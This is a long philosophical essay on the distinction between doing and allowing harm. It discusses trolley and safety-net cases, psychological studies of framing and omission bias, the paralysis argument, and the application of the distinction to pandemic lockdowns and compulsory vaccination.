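Samuel Scheffler (2004) starts from the practice of holding people responsible, and doesn't rely on ownership or on any particular account of how to distinguish doing from allowing. To hold ourselves to a moral requirement, he argues, we have to see ourselves as regulating our own conduct, which is something we do rather than merely allow. So we already attach special importance to what we do.

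Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. A morality that told us only to make the best use of every opportunity would treat people as instruments for producing good results. But we think people can deserve blame even when blaming them wouldn't be useful. Even if all this is right, it supports only some distinction between doing and allowing harm. It leaves open whether killing one person to save five is wrong, or whether killing one just needs a slightly better justification than letting one die.

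### Bennett, McMahan and the trolley

Bennett's scepticism follows from his own test, which looks at what share of a person's possible movements would have led to the harm, because it is hard to see why that share should matter morally. He thinks people believe in the doctrine anyway because avoiding killing someone is usually easy, while saving someone often requires sacrifice. When the two are equally difficult and nothing else differs, he sees no moral difference between killing and letting die.

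The case of Bob and the boulder is difficult for this explanation because Bob must give up his life to spare Victor in both versions, yet most people judge the two versions differently. Bennett could say that we are applying habits from ordinary cases, where the sacrifices do differ. That is possible, but the explanation would then need an additional psychological claim to fit the cases it was meant to explain.

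Bennett is more persuasive when he attacks a bad argument for the doctrine, that people can't be responsible for a death that would have happened without them. He points out that "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is quite unlike "I had nothing to do with it".

Jeff McMahan, who had earlier worked on refining the distinction, takes up this sort of scepticism in *A challenge to common sense morality* (1998). According to the challenge, the everyday belief rests on a more general contrast between ways conduct relates causally to outcomes, and a purely causal contrast has no moral weight. Quinn and Woollard can accept that a purely causal contrast has no moral weight. They think the distinction matters because of its connection with what belongs to whom.

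The trolley problem may seem to cast further doubt on the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn it, although she would be killing one person rather than letting five die. Derek Parfit (2017) used this case to argue that the direction a threat is heading gives us no reason not to redirect it. Kamm answers by putting five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equivalent, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but clearly she mustn't.

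The bystander case is compatible with the doctrine, but we still need an explanation of why saving five people justifies killing one on the tracks but not on the narrow path to the beach. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, changed her mind in 2008 and concluded that turning the trolley was wrong.

### Can we trust these intuitions?

Much of this relies on what seems right to people, and psychologists have found that what seems right can depend on the wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. One group read about how many people would be saved, and another about how many would die:

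| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

The two certain options are the same, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and the two gambles are also the same. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the wording affects whether they see an outcome as one or the other. Some philosophers have suspected that the doctrine rests on the same tendency. Killing someone seems to inflict a loss because he would otherwise have lived, while failing to save someone seems only to withhold a gain because he was already going to die.

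Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. A woman is driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, and she will arrive in time only if she runs over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run him over, and aversion to losses can't explain why.

But the reply doesn't show that our intuitions are reliable. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles with 49,564 participants, found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to a small effect (d = 0.22). Colombo (2024) suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing is a good rule of thumb in ordinary cases but less reliable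 in cases that are unusual or described in little detail. The repeal example is unusual, and people may well respond differently to "repeal will lead to 20 deaths" than to "the requirement saves 20 lives".

A related worry is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by omission less harshly than equal harm by action. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) asked people about vaccinating a hypothetical child when the vaccine could kill. Many were reluctant even when death from the vaccine was much less likely than death from the disease. They became more reluctant when told that some children belonged to a special risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children.

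Later studies support the general effect. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a well-known 1991 experiment, using 313 participants. According to the entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's record of replications, people again judged harm by action more immoral than harm by omission, with effects of d = 0.45 or more. A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found an overall effect of g = 0.45 on a similar scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign of publication bias.

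These figures show that people treat actions and omissions differently. They don't show that people are wrong to. Ritov and Baron call the reluctance to vaccinate an overgeneralization of the distinction to a case where it is irrelevant, and a defender of the doctrine can agree. Suppose a disease would kill 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine would kill 5. The same child faces either the larger risk or the smaller one, so nobody is using her body for someone else's benefit. Quinn's argument gives her parents no reason to choose the larger risk. (The experiments also mostly compare actions with omissions, which isn't quite the contrast the doctrine draws.)

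### A trip to the supermarket

A more recent objection grants that doing harm is harder to justify and tries to derive an absurd conclusion from it. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) ask us to consider driving to the supermarket for milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, so the trip may cause a different child to exist. That child then affects other people, including the timing of further conceptions.

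Some of these effects will be deadly. The average American motorist is in three or four accidents over a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so there is roughly one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. The trip will also prevent deaths, because it will keep some dangerous drivers from being born. Over the centuries, it could cause thousands of deaths or more and prevent thousands or more, and we have no reason to expect either number to be larger.

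Most people who accept the doctrine also think that reasons not to harm are stronger than reasons to benefit, and if so, the harms and benefits don't cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you shake the box, you get a dollar, but you also roll the dice. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. Surely you shouldn't shake the box, and driving to the supermarket looks much the same.

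If you sit still at home instead, people will die who would have lived had you gone out, but you seem merely to allow those deaths. The doctrine therefore appears to favour doing as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain that it favours sitting still in particular, because a person can sometimes do harm without moving, but they expect any alternative to be nearly as bad.

They think the best way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected benefits might be large enough to justify the harms. This would be extremely demanding. Deontologists would also lose one of their favourite complaints about consequentialism, that it asks too much of people.

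Charlotte Unruh offers an easier escape in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She proposes that when an action doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) gives an earlier version of the argument, using the example of a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts the rock there, she endangers drivers who were safe. Suppose instead that a rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall. If the new rock falls, it will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, so she may do harm to someone who would otherwise have been fine.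 But she hasn't raised any driver's risk. The trip to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because it is as likely to prevent any given future person's early death as to cause it.

MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated this kind of reply. In an example they borrow from Kamm, a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Every resident is more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that we should look at each harm separately, not at a person's overall prospects. The ambulance makes everyone more likely to be run over, even though it also makes them more likely to get to hospital in time. The trip to the supermarket has no such effect.

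This seems to me a good answer, but it depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If we counted all deaths on the road as one kind, the ambulance would reduce everyone's risk of that kind of harm, and the objection to buying it would disappear.

Unruh's exception doesn't cover the speaker in the repeal example. If the forecast is right, repeal makes some children more likely to die of an infection. Her campaigning makes repeal one percentage point more likely, so it raises those children's risk by a hundredth of that increase. The legislature would probably have repealed the requirement without her, but the one percentage point already accounts for that.

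## Is removing a barrier to harm a way of doing it or of allowing it?

The speaker in the repeal example never infects anyone. If she contributed to the children's deaths, she did so by helping to remove a rule that protected them from infection. Philosophers have long argued about simpler cases, in which someone's only act is to remove something that was keeping the victim safe. They call these safety net cases, after one of the best-known examples.

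The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four of them:

- The donation: the man in Bennett's example phones his accountant to stop a payment to a distant village. In this version the money would have saved lives, and people die without it.
- The respirator: a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive who will die without it, so he disconnects the first patient, who dies.
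- The safety net: someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground.
- The trapdoor: an innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls a lever, the trapdoor opens, and he hangs.

In all four cases, the agent removes something that would have kept the victim alive. Yet the donor and the doctor seem merely to allow death, while the enemy and the executioner seem to kill. A theory of doing and allowing has to explain this difference or show that it is only apparent.

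Quinn and Bennett count all four as doing harm. Foot, as philosophers usually read her, counts them all as allowing harm, and Samuel Rickless defends a view close to hers. McMahan and Woollard think it depends on the case. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put safety net cases in a third category.

| | Donation | Respirator | Safety net | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
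| Quinn, Bennett | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Foot, as usually read | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Rickless | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing |
| McMahan | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Doing, but perhaps allowing if the agent owns the trapdoor |
| Woollard | Allowing | Allowing, if the patient has no special claim to the machine | Doing | Probably doing |
| Hanser | Preventing a rescue | Preventing a rescue | Preventing a rescue | Preventing a rescue |
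| Hall | Denying a resource | Denying a resource | Denying a resource | Denying a resource |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling, or perhaps doing |

Woollard says "probably" because, on her account, an absence is part of a harmful sequence if it is contrary to what we normally presuppose, and we normally presuppose that a floor will stay in place.

### All doings, or all allowings

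The argument for calling all four cases doings is that each agent acts, and the victim would have lived if the agent had done nothing.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, reach a similar conclusion about life support. They argue that a person lets something happen only if it would also have happened had she made no decision, for instance because she was unconscious. If a doctor had fainted instead of disconnecting a patient's respirator, it would have kept running. So he causes the patient's death when he disconnects it, although Persson and Savulescu would say that the underlying disease kills the patient.

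Persson and Savulescu apply the distinction between doing and allowing to the case of Tony Bland, a man in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorized the removal of his feeding tube and treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu think that description would have fitted if his carers had not replaced a bag of food when it ran out, but that taking out the tube caused a change that led to his death. They don't infer that removing the tube was wrong, because they reject the doctrine of doing and allowing.

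Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, replies that an action can make the difference between life and death without being a killing. For example, writing a do-not-resuscitate order is an action, and some patients would have lived without one. But even people who call turning off a ventilator a killing don't say that the doctor killed those patients by writing the order.

Bronner also describes a doctor who stops a shooting victim's bleeding by putting her fingers in the bullet holes. The man is competent to make his own decisions and demands that she stop touching him. She takes her fingers out, and he bleeds to death. Bronner argues that to stop preventing his death in this way is just to allow something else to kill him.

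This argument is persuasive in the case of the doctor with her fingers in the man's wounds, but that man has refused her help. The patient on the respirator has refused nothing, and the doctor removes the machine for the sake of other people. Perhaps we excuse the first doctor because of the man's refusal, whether her action counts as doing harm or allowing it.

According to *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, which concerns treatment that doctors stop because resources are scarce, most jurisdictions and many ethicists regard both withholding and withdrawing treatment as omissions. That is why many jurisdictions permit doctors to withdraw treatment but not to give a lethal injection. "Omission" is a strange word for switching off a machine, though. It would be clearer to say that the doctor acts, and by acting allows the patient to die.

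The view that every safety net case is a case of allowing harm is hardest to accept when an enemy pulls the net away. Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He says a firefighter who moves the net from under one jumper to catch five others merely allows the one to die, and so does a passer-by who moves it for the same reason. The enemy does the same thing to the net, and on this view his act horrifies us because he wants the jumper dead.

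Rickless agrees that the executioner who opens the trapdoor does harm, but denies that this is a safety net case. The jumper was already falling when his enemy arrived, whereas nothing threatened the man on the gallows until the executioner pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a new harmful sequence.

This may look like special pleading, because Rickless holds that the old man whose neighbour stops lighting his furnace was already under threat while he was still warm. By the same reasoning, a noose would seem to threaten a man who is still standing on the gallows. Rickless could answer that the cold would have reached the old man if everyone had left him alone, while the man on the gallows would have gone on standing there. That seems a real difference, but it means we can't classify a removal just by seeing that someone took a barrier away.

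Another example is a gun whose trigger just releases a spring. Jonathan Schaffer used it, among other examples, in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) to argue that a cause need not be physically connected to its effect. In *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), he objected to the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that absences can't be causes, arguing that it forces Moore to deny that beheading causes death.

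If removing a barrier were always a way of allowing harm, many shootings would count as allowing harm rather than doing it. Rickless can say that the person in front of the gun, like the man on the gallows, was in no danger until someone acted. But the distinction would then depend mostly on whether a threat already exists, and people will disagree about when one does.

### McMahan's test

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) aimed to defend the distinction between killing and letting die against the charge that it doesn't match common intuitions. He also suggested that those intuitions may seem less well grounded once we understand the distinction.

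On his test, someone who withdraws a barrier merely allows the harm if and only if:

- he provided the barrier, and
- the barrier is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative.

On McMahan's account, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it was either not yet operative or not self-sustaining. Otherwise he does harm. A barrier is operative once it is holding off the harm, and self-sustaining if it needs nothing more from its provider to continue. Persson and Savulescu explain that "anything more" covers more than effort. A machine that runs by itself still isn't self-sustaining if it keeps using the provider's resources.

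Take the firefighter who moves his own net to catch five other people. He provided the net. It stands up by itself, so it is self-sustaining, but the jumper hasn't landed in it yet, so it isn't operative. The firefighter therefore allows the jumper's death. The enemy didn't provide the net, so he does harm, and we don't need to ask anything else about it. (A second firefighter who moved the net could count as acting for the first, or as part of the same team.)

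The doctor who removes the respirator also allows the death, though for a different reason. The respirator is operative, because it is already keeping the patient alive. But the doctor provided it on the hospital's behalf, and it isn't self-sustaining, because the hospital can't use it for anyone else while this patient is using it.

McMahan's test also makes sense of a boy who pulls his finger out of a cracking dike. The boy provided the barrier, and it needed him to stay there, so he allows the villagers to drown. If he had instead plugged the crack with a stone he found lying about and removed it a year later, the test would count him as doing harm, because the villagers' safety would no longer have depended on anything of his.

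The trapdoor is a problem for this test. Suppose the executioner owns it. He provided the barrier, and it is operative because it is holding the man up. But it may not be self-sustaining, because it stays in place only through the continued use of his property. If it isn't, the test implies that an executioner who owns the trapdoor merely allows an innocent man to hang when he pulls the lever.

McMahan's 1993 wording might avoid the conclusion that an executioner who pulls the lever merely lets the man die. It describes an agent who "is not causally responsible" for the victim's need for protection, whereas an executioner who put the noose on the man clearly is. But the wording doesn't avoid that conclusion if somebody else put the noose on. Persson and Savulescu add that McMahan doesn't regard the condition as essential. McMahan says that if a man infects someone, keeps him alive and then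 disconnects him, the infecting may turn out to be a killing but the disconnecting is still letting die. By the same reasoning, an executioner who did both would kill the man by putting on the noose but merely let him die by pulling the lever.

Persson and Savulescu think the underlying mistake is to make the test depend on ownership. A person's resources are the ones he may rightfully use, so McMahan seems to classify some withdrawals as allowings because they are permissible. The doctrine of doing and allowing can't then explain why they are permissible without circular reasoning. They also discuss an implication McMahan accepts, that a man who bred the fish in his aquarium lets them die if he takes them out. On this view, if one fish from the sea were among them, he would kill that fish and let the others die.

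### Whose barrier is it?

In Woollard's account, whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm depends largely on who owns the barrier. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), she describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. A parked car would stop the boulder, but Bob drives the car away, and Victor dies. Woollard says that Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but merely allows harm if the car is Bob's own.

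She then supposes, as in her earlier example, that a snake has bitten Bob and he must drive to hospital to survive. She thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's. Bob bears Victor no malice in either version, so Rickless's explanation of the enemy and the net won't account for the difference. Rickless might say that taking Victor's car is also theft, but that alone would hardly make it wrong for a dying man to borrow a car. Taking this car is so serious because Victor is using it to stay alive.

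Woollard's account isn't circular in the way McMahan's is, because we can know whose car it is without knowing whether Bob may drive it away. If he moves his own car out of the boulder's path because he wants an ice cream, he merely allows Victor's death on her account, even though he behaves appallingly. So she doesn't call removals "allowings" just because she approves of them. But ownership is partly a moral matter, so her distinction isn't morally neutral, which is enough for Persson and Savulescu to object.

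Woollard also denies that driving your own car away is morally the same as failing to park it there. She thinks allowing harm by action differs morally from allowing it by inaction, though the difference between using your own barrier and using the victim's is much larger.

### A third category

Some removals look like doings and others like allowings, perhaps because they are neither. Hanser proposed in 1999 that they belong to a third category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. His moral conclusions are close to McMahan's in practice.

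Hall (2008) calls these cases "denials of resources". One of his three arguments is that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which isn't true of ordinary doings and allowings. Someone who takes away a net or a car may have a much better defense if it was his, but owning a boulder is no defense for crushing a man with it. Hall also thinks that the constraint against ordinary harming comes from personal rights that people have before there are any political arrangements, and that the rules about denying resources don't come from such rights.

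This fits the net and the car well, but the trapdoor less well. The man on the gallows has no right to any part of it, yet dropping him through the trapdoor seems as bad as pushing him off a cliff.

In a 2016 book on global poverty, Barry and Øverland distinguish enabling harm from doing and allowing it. They ask whether an action explains how the agent was relevant to the harm, and whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the victim. Both are true when someone does harm, and neither is true when someone allows it. When someone enables harm, an action explains their relevance, but no complete process connects it to the victim. For example, if Sue kicks a rock out of the path of a rolling cart, which then injures Bill, her energy goes into the rock and perhaps a nearby tree, but none of it reaches Bill.

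Barry and Øverland believe the differences between doing, enabling and allowing harm matter morally because people who do or enable harm "give rise to cost", meaning that where they are or what they do results in harm to someone. People who do harm usually have more control over whether this happens than people who enable it. We can therefore expect someone to bear more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. For example, Barry and Øverland think it is obviously wrong to take a rock to shield your own leg from one runaway cart if removing the rock lets another cart kill somebody, but Woollard doesn't find this obvious at all.

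On their account, removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm rather than enabling it. If a rock is holding a parked cart in place at the top of a hill and Sue removes the rock, they say she does harm, because she releases energy stored in the cart even though she doesn't push it. This also explains why firing a gun counts as doing harm, since the trigger releases the energy in a spring. It may also mean that the executioner does harm, since a man standing over a trapdoor is poised to fall much as the cart is poised to roll.

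Woollard objects that Barry and Øverland don't explain what transferring energy and releasing it have in common. She also points out that an unbroken sequence can run through a wedding, a bank transfer or the passing of a law, where following the energy doesn't help. These examples limit how far the account applies to politics, but they don't refute it, because it was meant for simple physical cases.

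### A cart, a rock and 720 Americans

Barry and Øverland also had some evidence about how other people classify these cases. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), which they wrote with the philosopher Matthew Lindauer, reports three online experiments the three of them ran. Each had 240 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nobody could take part twice.

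Each participant read one of eight very short stories, and 30 people read each story. In every story a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or stands by when he could have stopped the cart. In half the stories John knows that Tom is in danger and could easily have behaved differently. In the other half he doesn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

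In the first experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second added "enabling harm" as a third option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Does he know of the danger? | "Doing", out of two options | "Enabling", out of three options | Should compensate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
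| Pushes the cart | Yes | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| | No | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removes the rock | Yes | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| | No | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| | No | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Stands by | Yes | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| | No | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

The physical events are the same whether or not John knows about Tom. Yet 63% of participants said John did harm when he removed the rock knowing about Tom, compared with only 20% when he removed it without knowing. These percentages are rough, since only 30 people judged each story. The 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 78% for the first figure and 10% to 37% for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

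Barry and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that people regard removing the rock as enabling. The evidence for this is good when John is innocent but very weak when he knows about the danger. In the latter case, people split almost evenly, with 11 choosing "enabling", 10 "doing" and 9 "allowing".

The answers about pushing the cart are also awkward for them. When John pushed it without knowing that Tom was there, 16 of 30 people called this "enabling", although pushing a cart into someone is the standard example of doing harm and removes no barrier. Some participants may have wanted a gentler word for an honest mistake. Barry and Øverland later wrote that a person who pushes the cart does harm whether or not she foresees the injury. They added that they knew of nobody who would say otherwise, but 43% of the people who read about the innocent push in their first experiment had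 said "allowing".

The compensation ratings are better evidence for a third category. People thought John owed about as much for knowingly removing the rock as for knowingly pushing the cart, and clearly more than for knowingly standing by. When he didn't know what he was doing, the rating for removing the rock was no higher than for standing by (2.50 against 2.63), while the rating for pushing the cart was still 4.87. So people treated removal like doing harm when John knew what he was doing and like allowing harm when he didn't, which we wouldn't expect if removals were all doings or all allowings.

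However, participants were asked who should pay afterwards, which is a question of liability. They thought an innocent man who pushed the cart owed slightly more than a man who knowingly watched it roll into Tom, but presumably not because they thought the innocent man was the worse person. We can't tell from these ratings how good a reason someone would need to remove a rock.

The speaker in the repeal example has read the forecast, so in that respect she is like the John who knows about Tom. But he can move a rock without anyone's agreement, while she has to persuade a legislature.

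### Does disapproval come first?

Rickless's claim about malice looks more plausible given these results, since what John knew plainly affected what people said he did. In two earlier experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008, *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*) similarly found that people were more likely to describe behaviour as actively doing something, rather than passively allowing it, when they considered it morally bad. These results suggest that people sometimes judge how wrong the behaviour was before deciding whether someone did or allowed harm, although philosophers usually assume that the decision about doing or allowing comes first.

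Judgments about what caused a death can shift in the same way. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* describes experiments in which people read about surgeons removing organs from a patient in an irreversible coma. The patient's condition and the operation were the same in every version. People who read a morally favourable version were more likely to say that the donor was already dead and that the surgery did not cause the death. The pattern held in a second group with different stories.

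This only partly helps Rickless. If malice makes us more inclined to say that the enemy killed the jumper, good intentions may make us more inclined to say that the doctor and the firefighter only let people die. We would then have as much reason to distrust the cases that support his view as the case that counts against it.

Moral disapproval doesn't fully explain why people call an act a killing, either. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. If people called acts killings only because they disapproved of them, the same features should have affected both judgments.

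Small online experiments like the one with the cart can show that a group of people changed their answers when one detail of a story changed, but not how people elsewhere would answer, or whether the same people would say the same about a respirator or a law. Majority opinion also can't settle whether enabling is a separate moral category or whether the doctrine of doing and allowing is true. But philosophers who defend the doctrine usually present it as part of common-sense morality, so they can't ignore evidence that people are unsure how to apply it.

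The stories also left out who owned the rock, which is the detail Woollard considers most important. In 2019 she wrote that she would be interested to know whether people's judgments about Victor's car are as unstable as their judgments about the rock. If most people said that Bob did harm whether or not he knew Victor was there, that would be some evidence that ownership, and not just disapproval, makes removing a barrier seem like doing harm.

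## Does a person who spreads an infection do harm or fail to prevent it?

Measles reaches a child because an infected person breathes near her, whereas a boulder can roll downhill without anyone's involvement. So we need to know whether a school vaccination requirement prevents harm that her classmates would do to her or harm that would merely happen to her. If the doctrine of doing and allowing is true, the answer affects how much officials can fairly demand.

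Philosophers argued about this in 2020, when governments told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19.

### Is staying at home a rescue?

Alec Walen and Bashshar Haydar treated it as one in an article published that May. Woollard sets out their argument in *Can Staying at Home be Saving Lives and Avoiding Killing?* (2020). In one example, you have put your retirement savings into a Bugatti, a rare and valuable car. On a walk, you see a boulder heading for a small child. You can't reach her, but you can divert the boulder, which will then roll towards your car. Most people think you must divert it.

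Yet most people think that, without the boulder, you would have been allowed to keep the car, even though selling it and giving the money to charity could have saved many children. Walen and Haydar's explanation is that you can meet a demand in an emergency and still have a life of your own, but you can't if you must always give up whatever would save lives. They concluded that people should make large sacrifices to contain the virus if the pandemic was a one-off emergency, but that the rules would have to let people get on with their lives if it became "a new normal".

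The philosopher Helen Frowe replied in June that someone who stays at home and doesn't infect you has refrained from harming you, not saved your life. Frowe compares two cases. In the first, Alice is drowning, and Betty can save her only by losing an arm. In the second, Betty is running from an attacker who will cut off her arm, and she can escape only by trampling Alice to death. Most people think Betty may let Alice drown but may not trample her, although the choice in both cases is between Betty's arm and Alice's life. So if lockdowns stop people from harming each other, Walen and Haydar's comparison with rescue understates the burden that lockdowns may acceptably impose.

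The contrast between an emergency and a new normal also matters less on Frowe's view. Betty still wouldn't be allowed to trample people if attackers chased her every week. But people can't be required to stay at home forever, even though anyone who goes out in winter might pass on flu. The limit has to come from weighing the risk a person imposes against how much she would have to give up to avoid it.

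Woollard agrees with Frowe that a person who spreads an infection does harm. Suppose a woman with the virus takes a bus. She breathes out virus particles and leaves more on the back of a seat, and another passenger picks them up, falls ill and infects his family. In Foot's terms, the woman starts the harmful sequence. She didn't merely fail to stop a separate threat to the passenger, because there was none. Woollard thinks any account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm should count this as doing harm.

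Even so, Woollard sees some truth in the British slogan "Stay at home. Save lives." The sacrifice or willpower involved in staying at home doesn't make it a rescue, since Betty could need both to keep from trampling Alice. Similarly, a smoker who needs all sorts of tricks to keep himself from lighting up next to someone has still only refrained from harming her when he succeeds.

On Woollard's account, whether complying with a rule counts as doing something depends on how tightly the rule confines people. The fact that someone is not in Scotland is negative because it rules out only one place, while the fact that she is at 221b Baker Street is positive because it specifies where she is. An order to stay at that address requires her to make a positive fact true, so complying counts as doing something. Complying with a strict enough order is therefore both a rescue and a way of refraining from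 harm, since she would do harm if she went out and infected someone.

In cases like this, someone has to act to avoid being a threat, for reasons that neither she nor her potential victims control. Going out imposes on other people's bodies, but having to stay in for their sake imposes on her. Woollard thinks the sacrifice required in such cases is unlikely to be quite the same as in an ordinary rescue or an ordinary case of not harming. A government may be entitled to keep the infected person at home even if it couldn't force her to rescue a stranger, because governments may stop citizens from imposing on one another. But it may also owe her extra protection, such as income support.

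It is odd for what a government owes people who have lost their wages to depend on how tightly a rule restricts where they can go. Many stay-at-home orders let people out to shop or exercise, and an hour's walk each day would hardly change the government's obligation. The case for income support seems to rest mainly on people losing a great deal because of a danger they didn't create. That is equally true of a bar owner who must close her bar but may go wherever she likes.

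### Small risks and long chains

Betty is certain to kill Alice if she tramples her, but someone who leaves home during a pandemic will probably kill nobody. Christian Barry and Seth Lazar consider this difference in *Justifying Lockdown* (2020).

Barry and Lazar separate three arguments for lockdown. Lockdown might be in each person's own interest, people might owe it to others to accept some burdens for much larger benefits, or governments might be entitled to stop people from imposing excessive risks on each other. The last argument also supports laws against speeding and selling unpasteurized milk. Barry and Lazar think it can justify requiring people to bear much greater burdens than an appeal to altruism can, though none of the three settles the matter without facts about how large the risks and burdens are.

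One doubt about the argument from risk is that a person who goes out is very unlikely to kill any particular individual. Barry and Lazar reply that if you knew your action would kill one person in a hundred, not knowing which one shouldn't comfort you much.

Another doubt is that most of the people who fall ill will have caught the virus from someone further down the chain. Barry and Lazar assumed that, without restrictions or a good system of testing and isolation, each infected person would infect two or three others. At two each, one infected bus passenger would lead to 2,046 further cases after ten rounds of transmission. Barry and Lazar accept that other people's choices can reduce her accountability for the later cases, but they think it matters more that she could foresee those cases.

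The objection that everybody will catch the virus anyway is harder to answer. Barry and Lazar say that each of us can at least signal a willingness to cooperate. That may be a good reason to stay at home, but it is a different reason from not harming people. A more direct answer is that the passenger still does harm if she infects a man who would otherwise have caught the virus from his brother, just as Franz does harm even though his colleague would otherwise have tortured the same victim to death.

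Other sources of infection do change how much good a precaution will do. *A Scalar Approach to Vaccination Ethics* gives the example of Jackie, who gets vaccinated to protect her Uncle G. If he has many other infected contacts and will catch the disease regardless, she has less reason to get vaccinated for his sake. Similarly, 2,046 cases would overstate the difference the bus passenger makes, because many of those people would have caught the virus from somebody else.

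Barry and Lazar add that it would be wrong to advertise a willingness to undermine the collective defence by protesting against lockdown. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier remark that the protesters were raising a sensible question that deserved a reasoned response. Someone can obey every rule while arguing that the rules should end, and in that case her argument is not a sign that she is unwilling to cooperate.

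### Refusing a vaccine

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher who defends compulsory vaccination, compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air. The shooter isn't aiming at anyone and will probably hit nobody, but he endangers bystanders who have a right not to be shot. Flanigan thinks people likewise have a right not to be infected, and that neither religious freedom nor the right to refuse medical treatment entitles anyone to put others at risk.

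The obvious objection is that firing a gun is an action, while going without a vaccine is an omission. In *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* (2020), Alberto Giubilini acknowledges that there might be a moral difference between creating a risk by vaccinating a child and creating one by not vaccinating.

But the refusal itself doesn't infect anyone. Infection happens later, when the child goes to school and coughs. Similarly, a driver who never has his brakes serviced is omitting to do something, but he does harm when he runs into a pedestrian, and it is no defence that the harm began with an omission.

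Vaccination therefore looks rather like Woollard's strict lockdown, because a person must do something to avoid becoming a possible threat. Someone who wants to avoid the vaccine has alternatives, though they are unattractive. Euzebiusz Jamrozik, Toby Handfield and Michael Selgelid, in *Victims, Vectors and Villains?*, suggest that she could live as a hermit, or deliberately catch the disease and isolate until she was no longer contagious. More practically, they propose an extra tax on people who opt out, to fund health programmes for those who can't be vaccinated for medical reasons.

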